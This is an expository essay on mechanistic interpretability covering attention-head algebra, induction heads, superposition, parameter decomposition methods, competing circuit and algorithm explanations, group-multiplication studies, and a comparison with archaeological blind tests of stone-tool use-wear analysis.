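In a model with one layer and no MLP, the lists $h$ that reach a head come straight from the tokens. If we ignore position, two tables therefore describe the head completely, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The attention table holds the attention score for every pair of tokens. The output table shows how much full attention to one token adds to the score of each possible next token.

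Suppose the vocabulary contains only the tokens A, B and C, and the output table is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0\\0&2&0\\0&0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

If the head gives all its attention to an A, it adds 2 to A's score and nothing to the others. A token's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its score, so this multiplies A's odds against the other two tokens by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If all three were equally likely before, A's probability rises from 33% to 79%.

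This proves that the head has a copying effect on the direct path, which runs from the head's output straight to the scores. The calculation uses no text, and a person supplies only the token list.

The weights alone don't show how much an attention head will attend to a token A in a given text. Suppose the head's attention table has a score of 3 for attending from B to A, and 0 for every other pair. In the text "A C B", the head gives A 91% of its attention and adds 1.8 to A's score as the next token. In a text with one A, 50 Bs and 50 Cs that ends in B, A gets only 17% of the attention. The rest goes to the Bs and Cs and raises their scores by more than A's, so the same weights now lower A's odds by about 40%.

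In a deeper network, later layers may also cancel what the head adds. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads erase information that earlier layers have written, because their weights produce the negative of what they receive. They caution that these neurons and heads may erase information only in some cases.

Even for a one-layer model, the tables are too large for anyone to read. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, each table would have about 2.5 billion entries, so a researcher has to decide what to look for. A statistic that measures copying will find copying heads, but it won't reveal a pattern that nobody thought to measure.

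### Two heads that complete a pattern

In a model with two attention layers, a head in the second can use the output of a head in the first. The best-known example is the induction head, which completes repeated patterns. If "Lewis Binford" has appeared once in a text and "Lewis" appears again, an induction head raises the score of "Binford" as the next word.

In the text "A B C A", it works like this:

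1. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it and adds information about that earlier token. The list at B's position now records that A came before B.
2. At the final A, a head in the second layer attends to positions that record an A before them. Only B's position does.
3. The second head copies the token at that position, which raises the score of B.

The algebra of the second step combines weights from both layers. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the lists of numbers that the model assigns to A and B at the start. After the first layer, the list at B's position is $e_B+W_O^{(1)}W_V^{(1)}e_A$. The second head's attention score from the final A to this position therefore includes the term

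$$(W_Q^{(2)}e_A)\cdot(W_K^{(2)}W_O^{(1)}W_V^{(1)}e_A)$$

Elhage and colleagues call products like $W_K^{(2)}W_O^{(1)}$ virtual weights because they act as a direct connection between two layers. Suppose this term is 5 when the two tokens match and 0 when they don't, and nothing else affects the attention score. B's position then gets 98% of the attention. If the second head has the output table $M$ from the earlier example, it adds almost 2 to B's output score.

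This is a much stronger argument from structure than a copying score for a single head. The first head has to attend to the previous token, the virtual weights have to match a token with itself, and the second head has to copy. A researcher can check each condition separately in the weights, and all three are unlikely to hold together by chance. The account also explains why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. Experiments are needed to determine how much these heads contribute to a large model's behaviour.

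### Why the parts of an ordinary network are hard to find

The algebra becomes much less useful once a network has MLPs. An MLP applies a nonlinear function between two sets of weights, for example by changing every negative number to zero, so a researcher can't combine them by multiplying. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis and reported much less success in understanding them.

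It's also unclear what to count as a part. Rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix connected to it, would change nearly all the individual numbers in those matrices but none of the model's outputs. A single entry of $W_O$ therefore means little on its own, whereas the entries of the output table stay the same under any such rotation.

Superposition is the usual explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes how small networks can learn to store five features in two dimensions, with the directions arranged like the points of a regular pentagon.

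For example, if each direction has length 1, it overlaps with its two neighbours by $\cos 72^\circ\approx0.31$ and with the other two by $\cos 144^\circ\approx-0.81$. When only feature 1 is active, the network's readings for the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. If the network subtracts 0.31 from each reading and sets negative results to zero, only feature 1 is left, at 0.69.

The method fails when features 1 and 3 are active together. They nearly cancel each other, so both readings are zero. Feature 2 lies between them and picks up 0.31 from each, so its reading is 0.31 even though it isn't active. The arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together. The overlaps are in the weights, but how often they cause errors depends on the data.

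Large networks are under strong pressure to use superposition. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. All of those neurons have to affect later layers through that stream.

Some researchers respond by training another model to read the weights, as Kabra and colleagues did to find backdoors. Others build networks that are easier to read, or look for better ways to divide up existing ones.

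### Networks built to be easier to read

One option is to replace the ordinary MLP with a bilinear layer. Each neuron in such a layer computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them together, with no other nonlinear function. If neuron $i$ has the input weights $w_i$ and $v_i$, and contributes to some output with strength $c_i$, the layer's total contribution to that output is

$$\sum_i c_i\,(w_i\cdot h)(v_i\cdot h)=h^{\top}Bh,\qquad B=\sum_i c_i\,w_iv_i^{\top}$$

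The matrix $B$ shows how much each pair of inputs contributes jointly to the output. For example, we can tell without running the network that a neuron computing $(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2)$ doesn't mix its two inputs. The product expands to $x_1^2-x_2^2$, so the first input can only raise the output and the second can only lower it.

Reading a network's weights still requires someone to choose which output to study and to know what the inputs stand for. This is easy in a single-layer image classifier, where the inputs are pixels and people have labelled the outputs, but the directions deep inside a language model have no labels. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim place a 2024 analysis of bilinear layers by Pearce and colleagues in a tradition of picking a behaviour and then finding the weights responsible for it. They consider such methods powerful when the behaviour is known in advance, but the methods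 don't give an overall account of what a model contains.

Another option is to train models with fewer weights to read. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained transformers while forcing most of the weights to be zero. The remaining weights formed compact circuits that people could follow, and the models kept some of their ability to predict text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim later tested one such model, trained on Python code, in which about 99% of the weights were zero.

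In a test published in July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim looked for a short rule describing when each remaining weight matters. They set one weight to zero, ran the model on text, and recorded where its predictions changed most. They gave these passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short computer programs. One rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

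To score a rule, they kept the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much this reduced the damage from removing the weight completely. They then repeated the test, keeping the weight only where the rule did not apply. Suppose removing a weight completely raises the loss by 0.0004. If keeping it only where the rule applies cuts that increase to 0.00004, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If keeping it only where the rule does not apply recovers 5%, the rule covers nearly all the places where the weight matters. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the effect, its opposite recovered no more than 25%, and it applied to no more than half of the text.

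The strictest test, which required a rule to hold up reliably across ten new samples of text, gave lower rates than the 12 to 31% in the abstract:

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15.0% |
| A sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| An ordinary model with the same design, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

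Sparse training clearly helps, though most nonzero weights still have no reliable rule. The rates also depend on which language model writes the rules and which rules it is allowed to write. Changing the language model shifted the rates by up to 30 percentage points in one comparison. One weight in the code model helps prevent the model from closing a quotation too early. When rules could refer only to the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When rules could also refer to the previous eight tokens, the best score was 0.83.

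Examining single weights can also correct a description based on activations. One neuron in the story model looks like a detector for verbs of speech, such as "whispered". It has 86 nonzero input weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Some raise its activation on speech verbs, but others lower it on verbs of thought, on "would" and "could", or at punctuation. "Detects speech verbs" is a fair summary of when the neuron is most active but leaves out much of what its weights do.

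This method studies individual weights, but it relies on data at almost every step. It runs the model on text to find where a weight matters, uses a language model to write the description, and then uses more text to test whether the description is good enough.

### Dividing a head into singular vectors

Most networks that people use are neither bilinear nor sparse, so a more general method has to divide up the weights they already have. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra, does this without any data. It writes a head's $W_OW_V$ as a sum of simple pieces:

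$$W_OW_V=\sum_i\sigma_i\,v_iu_i^{\top}$$

Each piece responds to one input direction, $u_i$, and writes one direction, $v_i$, to the residual stream. The number $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the connection.

In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) applied this to the image half of CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in a shared space. The shared space let them compare words with the directions that a head writes. They described each direction as a mixture of a few concepts, preferring concepts related to one another. The five best concepts for one direction included "winterwear", "barren trees in winter" and "late december". Those for another included "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which suggests that this direction represents pairs of things.

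The descriptions were accurate enough to be useful. Gentile and colleagues removed every piece whose description concerned backgrounds or locations, then tested the model on pictures of birds against misleading backgrounds. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.7%, and from 47.9% to 70.6% on the hardest group of pictures. Removing the same number of pieces at random slightly lowered accuracy. Their attempt to suppress violent and sexual content was much less successful. Given an unsafe text query, the model retrieved the matching safe image 29.5% of the time, up from 29.3%.

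Gentile and colleagues' method, which they call "data-free", finds the pieces without data but uses data to name them. To make the directions comparable with text, they subtract the average representation of the images in CC12M, a large dataset. The names come from ConceptNet, a database of about 1.35 million concepts. CLIP's text encoder, which was trained on captioned images, connects the names with the directions. In the bird experiment, they also used a language model to select which pieces to remove, based on the descriptions.

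The data-free step also handles superposition poorly, because singular vectors are always at right angles to one another and features in superposition aren't. If five features share two dimensions in a pentagon, the decomposition returns at most two directions. A regular pentagon also has no longest axis, so any two directions at right angles would do equally well, and the pair returned need not mean anything.

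### Dividing the weights by what the network uses

Parameter decomposition can find more pieces than there are dimensions, because it uses the network's behaviour to decide where to divide the weights. It assumes that a network uses only a few of its mechanisms on any one input. It therefore looks for pieces that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with most of them unnecessary on any given input.

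The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), worked on toy networks but was impractical for anything larger. Each piece took up as much memory as the whole network. APD also estimated the importance of each piece from gradients, which are often a poor guide to the effect of removing it. The researcher had to specify in advance how many pieces each input should use, which nobody knows for a real model.

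Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey's stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) uses smaller pieces, each of which connects one input direction with one output direction in a single matrix. For every piece $c$ and input $x$, it learns an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. It then replaces the matrix with

$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,U_cV_c^{\top},\qquad g_c(x)\le m_c\le1$$

where $U_c$ and $V_c$ are the piece's output and input directions, and each $m_c$ is a random number in the permitted range. Training adjusts the pieces so that the network gives the same output whatever the random numbers are, and it penalises high importance. If a piece has an importance of 0 on some input, anyone should be able to remove all or part of it there without changing the result. If its importance is 1, it has to stay.

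On the pentagon network, SPD used five of its 20 available pieces, one for each feature, and the rest shrank to almost nothing. This is the right answer, but SPD had access to inputs in which the features rarely occurred together, as well as the weights. In another toy network, SPD treated one matrix as a single mechanism, where APD had divided it into 100. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's result to a badly chosen setting. They could compare the two answers partly because the network was small.

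Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, trained a transformer with two layers and one head per layer on a task that requires induction, then decomposed it with SPD. Five of its six attention matrices needed only one piece each, and these pieces were important at the positions the two-step account predicts. The sixth, which carries the identity of the token to be copied, needed 11 pieces. This makes sense because a single direction isn't enough to tell the vocabulary's 128 tokens apart. They also confirmed that the first step depends on position. When they removed position information from the attending token, its attention to the previous token fell from 100% to 9%.

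Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 Small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. They found 96 active pieces, including a few that strongly affected the model's ability to name the right sport. Their choice of sentences largely determined what they could find, so the decomposition can't show what else the same weights do.

### Testing the pieces against an adversary

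Bushnaq and colleagues used the latest method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), on their 67-million-parameter language model in May 2026. SPD removes supposedly unimportant pieces by random amounts, but random trials can easily miss a combination of removals that damages the output. VPD also searches for the most damaging combination, then trains the pieces to withstand it.

For example, suppose one piece adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. The network is using both, since removing either one alone changes the score by 5. But they might seem unnecessary if they are only removed together, because the score then stays the same. An adversary that is free to remove just one will reveal that both are used.

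After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for the smallest set of pieces that could make this prediction and found six. Four carry information about femaleness from "princess", and two respond to "lost" and favour a pronoun. These six pieces don't fully explain the prediction. With only them active, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, but it fell below 0.0005 when an adversary could restore any amount of the other pieces.

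A search that took the adversary into account kept 150 pieces, but even that set is incomplete, since the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six pieces are enough to produce "her" but not to suppress the model's other possible predictions. They suspect many published circuits have the same problem, because researchers rarely test them against an adversary.

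Across the whole model, VPD used just under 10,000 of its 38,912 available pieces, with about 205 important at each token. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the unimportant pieces by random amounts, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 27% of its training. An adversary with 160 steps to search for a harmful combination could wreck the output entirely. They think the method should do better, but they don't want perfect robustness, because an adversary can also exploit chance interactions between parts that the network isn't using.

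One of their clearest results is that attention heads can be the wrong unit of analysis. Many language models have a "previous token head", which attends mostly to the token just before the current one. In this model, a single pair of pieces produces much of that behaviour across several heads. The researchers first noticed this in the weights, where the two pieces interacted most strongly at short distances. They then removed one of the pair, and attention to recent tokens fell sharply. Removing most of the other pieces of that type made very little difference.

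Even the calculation from the weights needed one fact from the data. Each piece is the product of two lists of numbers, and reversing the sign of both lists leaves the piece unchanged. The weights therefore don't determine whether two pieces usually increase or reduce attention. That depends on the sign of the activations they receive, so Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model on text to find the usual sign, which they admit is cheating "slightly".

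Data plays a larger role in choosing the pieces. VPD trains on ordinary text, and a second network predicts each piece's importance from the model's activations. With different text, other pieces might be unnecessary and the method might divide the weights differently. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey use this deliberately by choosing the inputs they care about and letting one large piece handle everything else. They extracted the part of a small transformer that handles CSS, a language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation that decomposing the whole model had required.

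The names of VPD's pieces also come from data, since an automated system labels each piece from examples of text on which it is active. The system makes mistakes. For example, two pieces tend to be active just after the first token of a text, whatever that token is, but the system gave them labels based on meaning rather than position.

A good label for a piece may still not explain what the piece is for. Another pair of pieces makes heads attend to earlier punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Bushnaq and colleagues make the sensible guess that this helps the model close brackets, continue lists and keep track of quotations, but they point out that finding out why the model carries this information forward would require knowing what later layers do with it.

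## Can the same structure fit several accounts of what it does?

Two researchers can agree about every weight in a network and still disagree about what its parts do. Archaeologists face equifinality, where different activities leave the same trace. With neural networks, the mismatch between structure and function takes three forms:

- Several circuits in one network can each reproduce the same behaviour.
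- Several algorithms can fit the same circuit.
- Several networks with different weights can carry out the same algorithm.

When more than one circuit or algorithm could explain a network's behavior, it is harder to say what each part does. This is less of a problem if many networks share an algorithm, because what researchers learn from one network may then apply to the others.

### One neuron, two gates

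Suppose a neuron's output is high when both of its inputs are high and low otherwise. If "high" means true, the neuron computes AND. If "low" means true, its output is true whenever either input is true, so it computes OR. Nothing in the neuron determines which value means true, but the two descriptions differ only in their labels and predict the same outputs.

*Paper Spotlight*, a 2025 blog post, gives an example in which the labels stay fixed. A small network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It has three hidden neurons. The values $h_1$ and $h_2$ copy the two inputs, and $h_3$ is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The output neuron turns on when

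$$h_1+h_2-2h_3>\tfrac12$$

One student groups the left side as $(h_1-h_3)+(h_2-h_3)$. The brackets mean "the first input but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and the output turns on if either is true, so the neuron is an OR gate. Another student adds 1 to both sides and groups the left side as $(1-h_3)+(h_1+h_2-h_3)$. Now the brackets mean "not both inputs" and "at least one input", and the output turns on only if both conditions are true, so the neuron is an AND gate.

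Experiments on the hidden neurons can't show which student is right. The three neurons have eight possible on-off patterns, and the inputs produce only four of them. Even if a researcher forced the other four, both students would predict the output correctly every time, because their formulas are the same sum with the brackets in different places. The post's conclusion that the true mechanism is subjective goes too far for the network as a whole, since both students agree that it computes XOR. But the weights don't justify the claim that "this neuron is an OR gate".

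### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained their first example, a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, to compute XOR. They then ran every possible circuit as a separate network, with everything else removed, and found that 85 of them still computed XOR perfectly.

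For each of these circuits, the researchers worked forward from the inputs, looking for logic gates that could describe each neuron. A gate was acceptable if its true and false outputs corresponded to non-overlapping ranges of the neuron's activation. Not counting interpretations that differed only by swapping true and false, the circuits had an average of 536 acceptable interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

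They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and the group found 159 ways of matching them to the network.

The group's list of 24 interpretations for a circuit in a similar network shows why such counts are so large. One neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are off, lower when one is on and lowest when both are on. The neuron computes "not both" if the middle level counts as true, and "neither" if it counts as false. Other differences on the list matter less. The first two interpretations differ only in what the output neuron would do if both neurons feeding it were false, which never happens for any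 input. The totals therefore exaggerate how much the explanations differ about the network's normal operation.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. These figures are underestimates because the group skipped circuits that kept more than 70% of a network's components. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

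### Many circuits in one language model

A simple example shows why a large network should contain many circuits for one task. Suppose ten attention heads each add 1 to the right answer's score, and a lead of 3 is enough for the network to choose it. Any three heads are then sufficient, which gives 120 possible circuits, and some pairs share no heads. But the network runs all ten heads at once, and they all do the same thing.

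In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits with little overlap, using sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. They looked for a small set of connections that could choose the right name with all the others set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. The two resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. Both chose the right name every time, and they shared only 96 connections. Two random sets of the same sizes would share only about 46, though the group calls the overlap close to chance.

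After 20 searches, 7,382 connections belonged to at least one circuit, but only 11 belonged to every circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop treating a circuit they discover as *the* mechanism for a task.

The small shared core's 11 connections can choose the right name more than 90% of the time on their own, and just three connections manage 86.7%. Those three form a path from the input through the first MLP to head 7 in layer 10, then to the output. McDougall and colleagues found that this head suppresses words that have already occurred. Since John appears twice in the sentence and Mary only once, a head that lowers the score of every name it reads would lower John's more, which may be how such a small circuit can choose Mary.

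Chen and colleagues argue that even these three connections aren't essential, because removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher. But when they removed all three from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, little better than chance. When they searched again with the three excluded, they found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. They found good circuits without the three connections only after splitting the sentences by the order of the names, so that the right answer was always the first name in one half and always the second in the other. A circuit could then succeed by using position alone, without using the repetition.

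Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reached a milder conclusion in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, although the two studies share an author. They gave five Pythia models lists of random words in which an earlier sequence began to repeat, and tested whether the models could supply the next word of that sequence. The words were drawn from four levels of frequency, from rare to common, or from a mixture. The researchers ran three searches in each of these five conditions and found 15 circuits per model, or 75 in total.

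The circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, two circuits for the same frequency level overlapped by 38.5% on average, and circuits for different levels by 36.6%. These differences do not show that the model copies rare and common words by partly different mechanisms, because the connections found for only one level also helped at the others. Adding them to a shared core improved accuracy at other levels 81 to 97% as much as at the original level. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

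Makou and colleagues compare the connections found at only one level to spandrels, by-products of the search rather than adaptations to rare or common words. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Separate ablations had shown that these networks used different parts for each rule, and the tests detected the difference.

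Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from how they define a shared core. A connection that turns up in 80% of searches has only about a 1% chance of turning up in all 20, so keeping only the connections found in every search can miss most of a real core. When Makou and colleagues kept only the connections found in all five conditions, accuracy in their largest model fell to 14% of the full circuit's. However, unlike Chen and colleagues, they did not deliberately search for circuits with little overlap, and their copying task is simpler.

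In either case, a head left out of a discovered circuit may still have a function. In the example with ten heads, every circuit of three leaves out seven heads that do the same job.

### Testing whether two networks share an algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying it. They make variants of each network by changing parts that shouldn't affect how it does the task, and measure how well a linear map converts one network's activations into another's. The score is near 1 if a network is no more similar to its own variants than to the other network, and near 0 if it is always more similar to its own variants.

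The researchers tried this test on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two count to find duplicates. The researchers made 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. The sorting algorithms averaged a score of 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms. The test could therefore detect differences that were hardly visible in the outputs.

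On sentences like the one about Mary and John, models from the same family mostly matched, with averages of 0.73 for the Pythia family and 0.92 for the GPT-2 family. The average between the families was 0.13, which agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. However, Sun and Toneva made their variants by changing parts outside those published circuits. If each published circuit is only one of many, some of the parts they changed may also belong to the mechanism.

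### The dispute over group multiplication

Two teams studied how the same kind of network combines rearrangements and reached different conclusions. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call this system a group and the combining operation multiplication. The networks had one hidden layer, and their task was to predict the result of multiplying two rearrangements.

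Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each rearrangement $a$ so that $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$, and they call such an assignment a representation. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

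$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

Here $c^{-1}$ is the rearrangement that undoes $c$, and tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when $c=ab$.

Adding hours on a clock is a simpler example of the same method. The matrix for $a$ hours is a rotation by $30a$ degrees, and the score for answer $c$ is $2\cos(30^\circ(a+b-c))$. For 5 + 9 hours, the correct answer of 2 o'clock scores 2, and 3 o'clock scores 1.73.

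The evidence for this account looked strong. Just two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in one network's output scores. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the remaining variation, the network's error on new examples fell by 70%.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained the same kind of network and concluded that its neurons track cosets. A typical coset here is the set of all rearrangements that move the object in place 1 to place 5. The researchers found no evidence that the network multiplied matrices, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers.

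A neuron can test for this coset by adding two numbers. The first number depends only on where the first rearrangement puts the object from place 1, and is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for places 1 to 5. The second depends only on which place the second rearrangement moves to place 5, and is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for the same places. The sum is zero exactly when the two places match, meaning the object from place 1 ends up in place 5. A positive sum turns the neuron on and rules out that outcome. With 25 such tests, one for each pair of places, the network can identify the answer.

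Stander and colleagues found that over 99% of the neurons fitted the cosets of some subgroup to some degree, and most fitted them almost perfectly. They also argued that most of the evidence for the matrix account was equally consistent with the coset account. One of their experiments distinguished the two. The neurons set negative sums to zero, so each one misses half of the cases it could rule out. If the coset account is right, using the absolute value instead should help, because negative sums would then count too. When they made this change, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell sharply, which the matrix account doesn't predict.

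Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each team had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how they fit together. The matrices the network uses also shuffle a small set of vectors. In the most common case there are five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and the matrix for a rearrangement shuffles them just as the rearrangement shuffles the objects. The rearrangements that send a given vector to the same place form a coset, so the same weights can have both a matrix structure and a coset structure.

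This also explained why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size, which had been a puzzle for the matrix account. Wu and colleagues showed that the common representation needs a set of five vectors, while the rarer one needs ten. A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of vectors, so it takes 25 neurons for the common representation and 100 for the rarer one.

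To compare the accounts, the researchers turned each explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy without trying every input. The program builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates an upper limit on how far the real network can differ from it. If the explanation lacks too much detail, the guaranteed accuracy falls to zero. Across 100 networks, the new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. The coset account gave no guarantee for any of them. The matrix account couldn't give a useful guarantee because it didn't explain how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

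The guarantees are good evidence for the new account where they succeed, but even that account gave a guarantee of zero for about half the networks. Wu and colleagues found that many of these networks didn't have the expected structure. They also warn that a zero isn't strong evidence against an explanation, because the guarantee depends on how someone chose to turn the explanation into a program. Experiments could also seem to support a wrong account. When the group repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account couldn't describe, the results still seemed to support that account.

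Later mathematical work supports part of the new account. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training drives each neuron towards a single representation that can't be split into smaller ones. The proof covers simplified networks that square their inputs and train on every possible example. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes one of its results as essentially equivalent to Wu and colleagues' main claim. But *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still find out which representations a network has learned only after training it.

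### Wiring diagrams of brains

Neuroscientists face a related problem with connectomes, which are maps of the connections between neurons. Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder argued in *From the Connectome to Brain Function* (2013) that such a map is not enough to explain what a nervous system does. Biologists had known how the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* are connected since the 1980s, but still could not work out its behaviour from the map. One reason is that the same wiring can produce different activity at different times, because chemicals called neuromodulators change how neurons respond and how strongly they affect one another.

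This argument applies less directly to artificial networks. A connectome leaves out many of the quantities that determine a brain's activity, but an artificial network's weights and architecture determine everything it will compute. The students who disagreed about the XOR network knew all its activations but had no reason to prefer one description of them over another.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen and colleagues showed how much researchers can learn from a connectome if they also assume what the system is for. They built a model of the fly's motion-detecting pathways using the known connections between 64 types of cell. The connectome didn't provide the properties of individual neurons and synapses, so they set these by training the model to detect motion in videos. The model's predictions agreed with measurements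 of real neurons from 26 studies. This is impressive support for the assumption that these pathways detect motion, but that assumption came from earlier knowledge of flies, not from the connectome.

### Narrowing the choice

Several explanations are often equally simple, so simplicity can't always decide between them. Méloux and colleagues found that it couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. The simplest circuit can also describe the whole network poorly. The three-connection path in GPT-2 is very simple, but removing any one of its connections hardly affects the model. Simplicity is more useful when an explanation must also be accurate, as in Wu and colleagues' guarantees, where a short calculation counts in an explanation's favor only if it establishes something true about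 the real network.

Requiring an explanation to cover more of what a network does can also help. When Méloux and colleagues trained each network on several logic gates at once, the number of valid explanations fell, though there was no clear further drop beyond four gates. In one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, the lowest overlap between circuits was 6% when they only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word. But wider coverage doesn't always help. Adding noise to the training inputs of the logic-gate networks reduced the number of circuits but increased the total number of interpretations.

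Rival accounts may also agree at a more abstract level. Earlier researchers had found two methods in networks that add numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Both place the numbers around a circle, but the "clock" method adds their angles and the "pizza" method averages their positions. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one algorithm, in which groups of neurons each narrow down the answer and the network combines their results. For example, if a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The networks use approximate versions of such clues, which work even when the fixed number is prime.

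A vague enough description, such as "it adds numbers", fits both methods. McCracken and colleagues' account is more specific. It predicts that the number of different wave patterns a network needs will grow only with the logarithm of the size of the circle, and their experiments confirmed this for both methods. But it doesn't distinguish an average from a sum of angles, so a researcher who wants to predict the effect of changing a particular weight still has to find out which method the network uses.

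## How often are functional claims right when the answer is known?

Several functions may fit the same structure. A known-answer test measures how often analysts pick the right one by asking them to infer a function that the organisers already know. Archaeologists have run such tests since the 1970s in blind trials of use-wear analysis, where analysts infer what material each newly made stone tool touched and how the tool moved.

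*On the importance of blind testing in archaeological science* (Evans, 2014) pooled the published blind tests, which include 642 attempts to identify a tool's use. Analysts named the right material 49.5% of the time, the right motion 68.7% of the time, and both 42.7% of the time. Motion is easier to identify, at least partly because it has fewer possible answers. Some tests were also much easier than others. Five analysts averaged 26% on the material in a 1986 test, while a single analyst scored 100% in a 2006 test with only six tools and three kinds of material.

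Evans warns against treating these averages as the error rate of ordinary use-wear analysis. In ordinary work, an analyst who isn't confident can write "undetermined" or say only that the material was hard. In a test designed to find weaknesses in the method, analysts have to give their best guess, including answers they would normally withhold. Bamforth, who took a test in 1990, answered as he would have in ordinary work. He correctly identified the material on 17 of 29 edges (59%), but he had marked five as unknown. He got 71% of the other 24 right.

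The tests are also too easy because they use new tools, which lack the damage that ancient tools pick up over thousands of years in the ground. In 1981 Vaughan put 32 tools that he had used himself through treatments that imitated trampling, handling and sieving. He waited four months, until he thought he had forgotten how he had used each one, then tried to identify their uses and got nine wrong. He blamed seven of the nine errors on the added damage.

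### References from the wrong stone

Most reference collections consist of flint tools, but people made tools from many other stones. In *‘Blind’ perspectives on microwear formation on southern African lithic raw materials*, Taipale, Lepers and Rots tested whether knowledge of flint carries over to other stones. Lepers used tools of five kinds of stone for 15 to 20 minutes each, on jobs such as cutting reeds, scraping hide and digging. Taipale, who had several years' experience with flint, then examined 22 of the tools, with only flint and a few quartz tools for comparison. The table shows the share of available points Taipale scored, with half points for partly correct answers.

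| Stone | Tools | Motion | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicified mudstone | 5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Hornfels | 5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Quartz | 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Quartzite | 5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Dolerite | 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Mudstone and hornfels chip in roughly the same way as flint, so the flint references worked fairly well for them. Dolerite, a volcanic rock with large crystals, developed hardly any flint-like wear. Taipale could usually tell that the dolerite tools had been used, but not how or on what. There were only three of these tools, which is too few to show that nobody could learn to interpret wear on dolerite.

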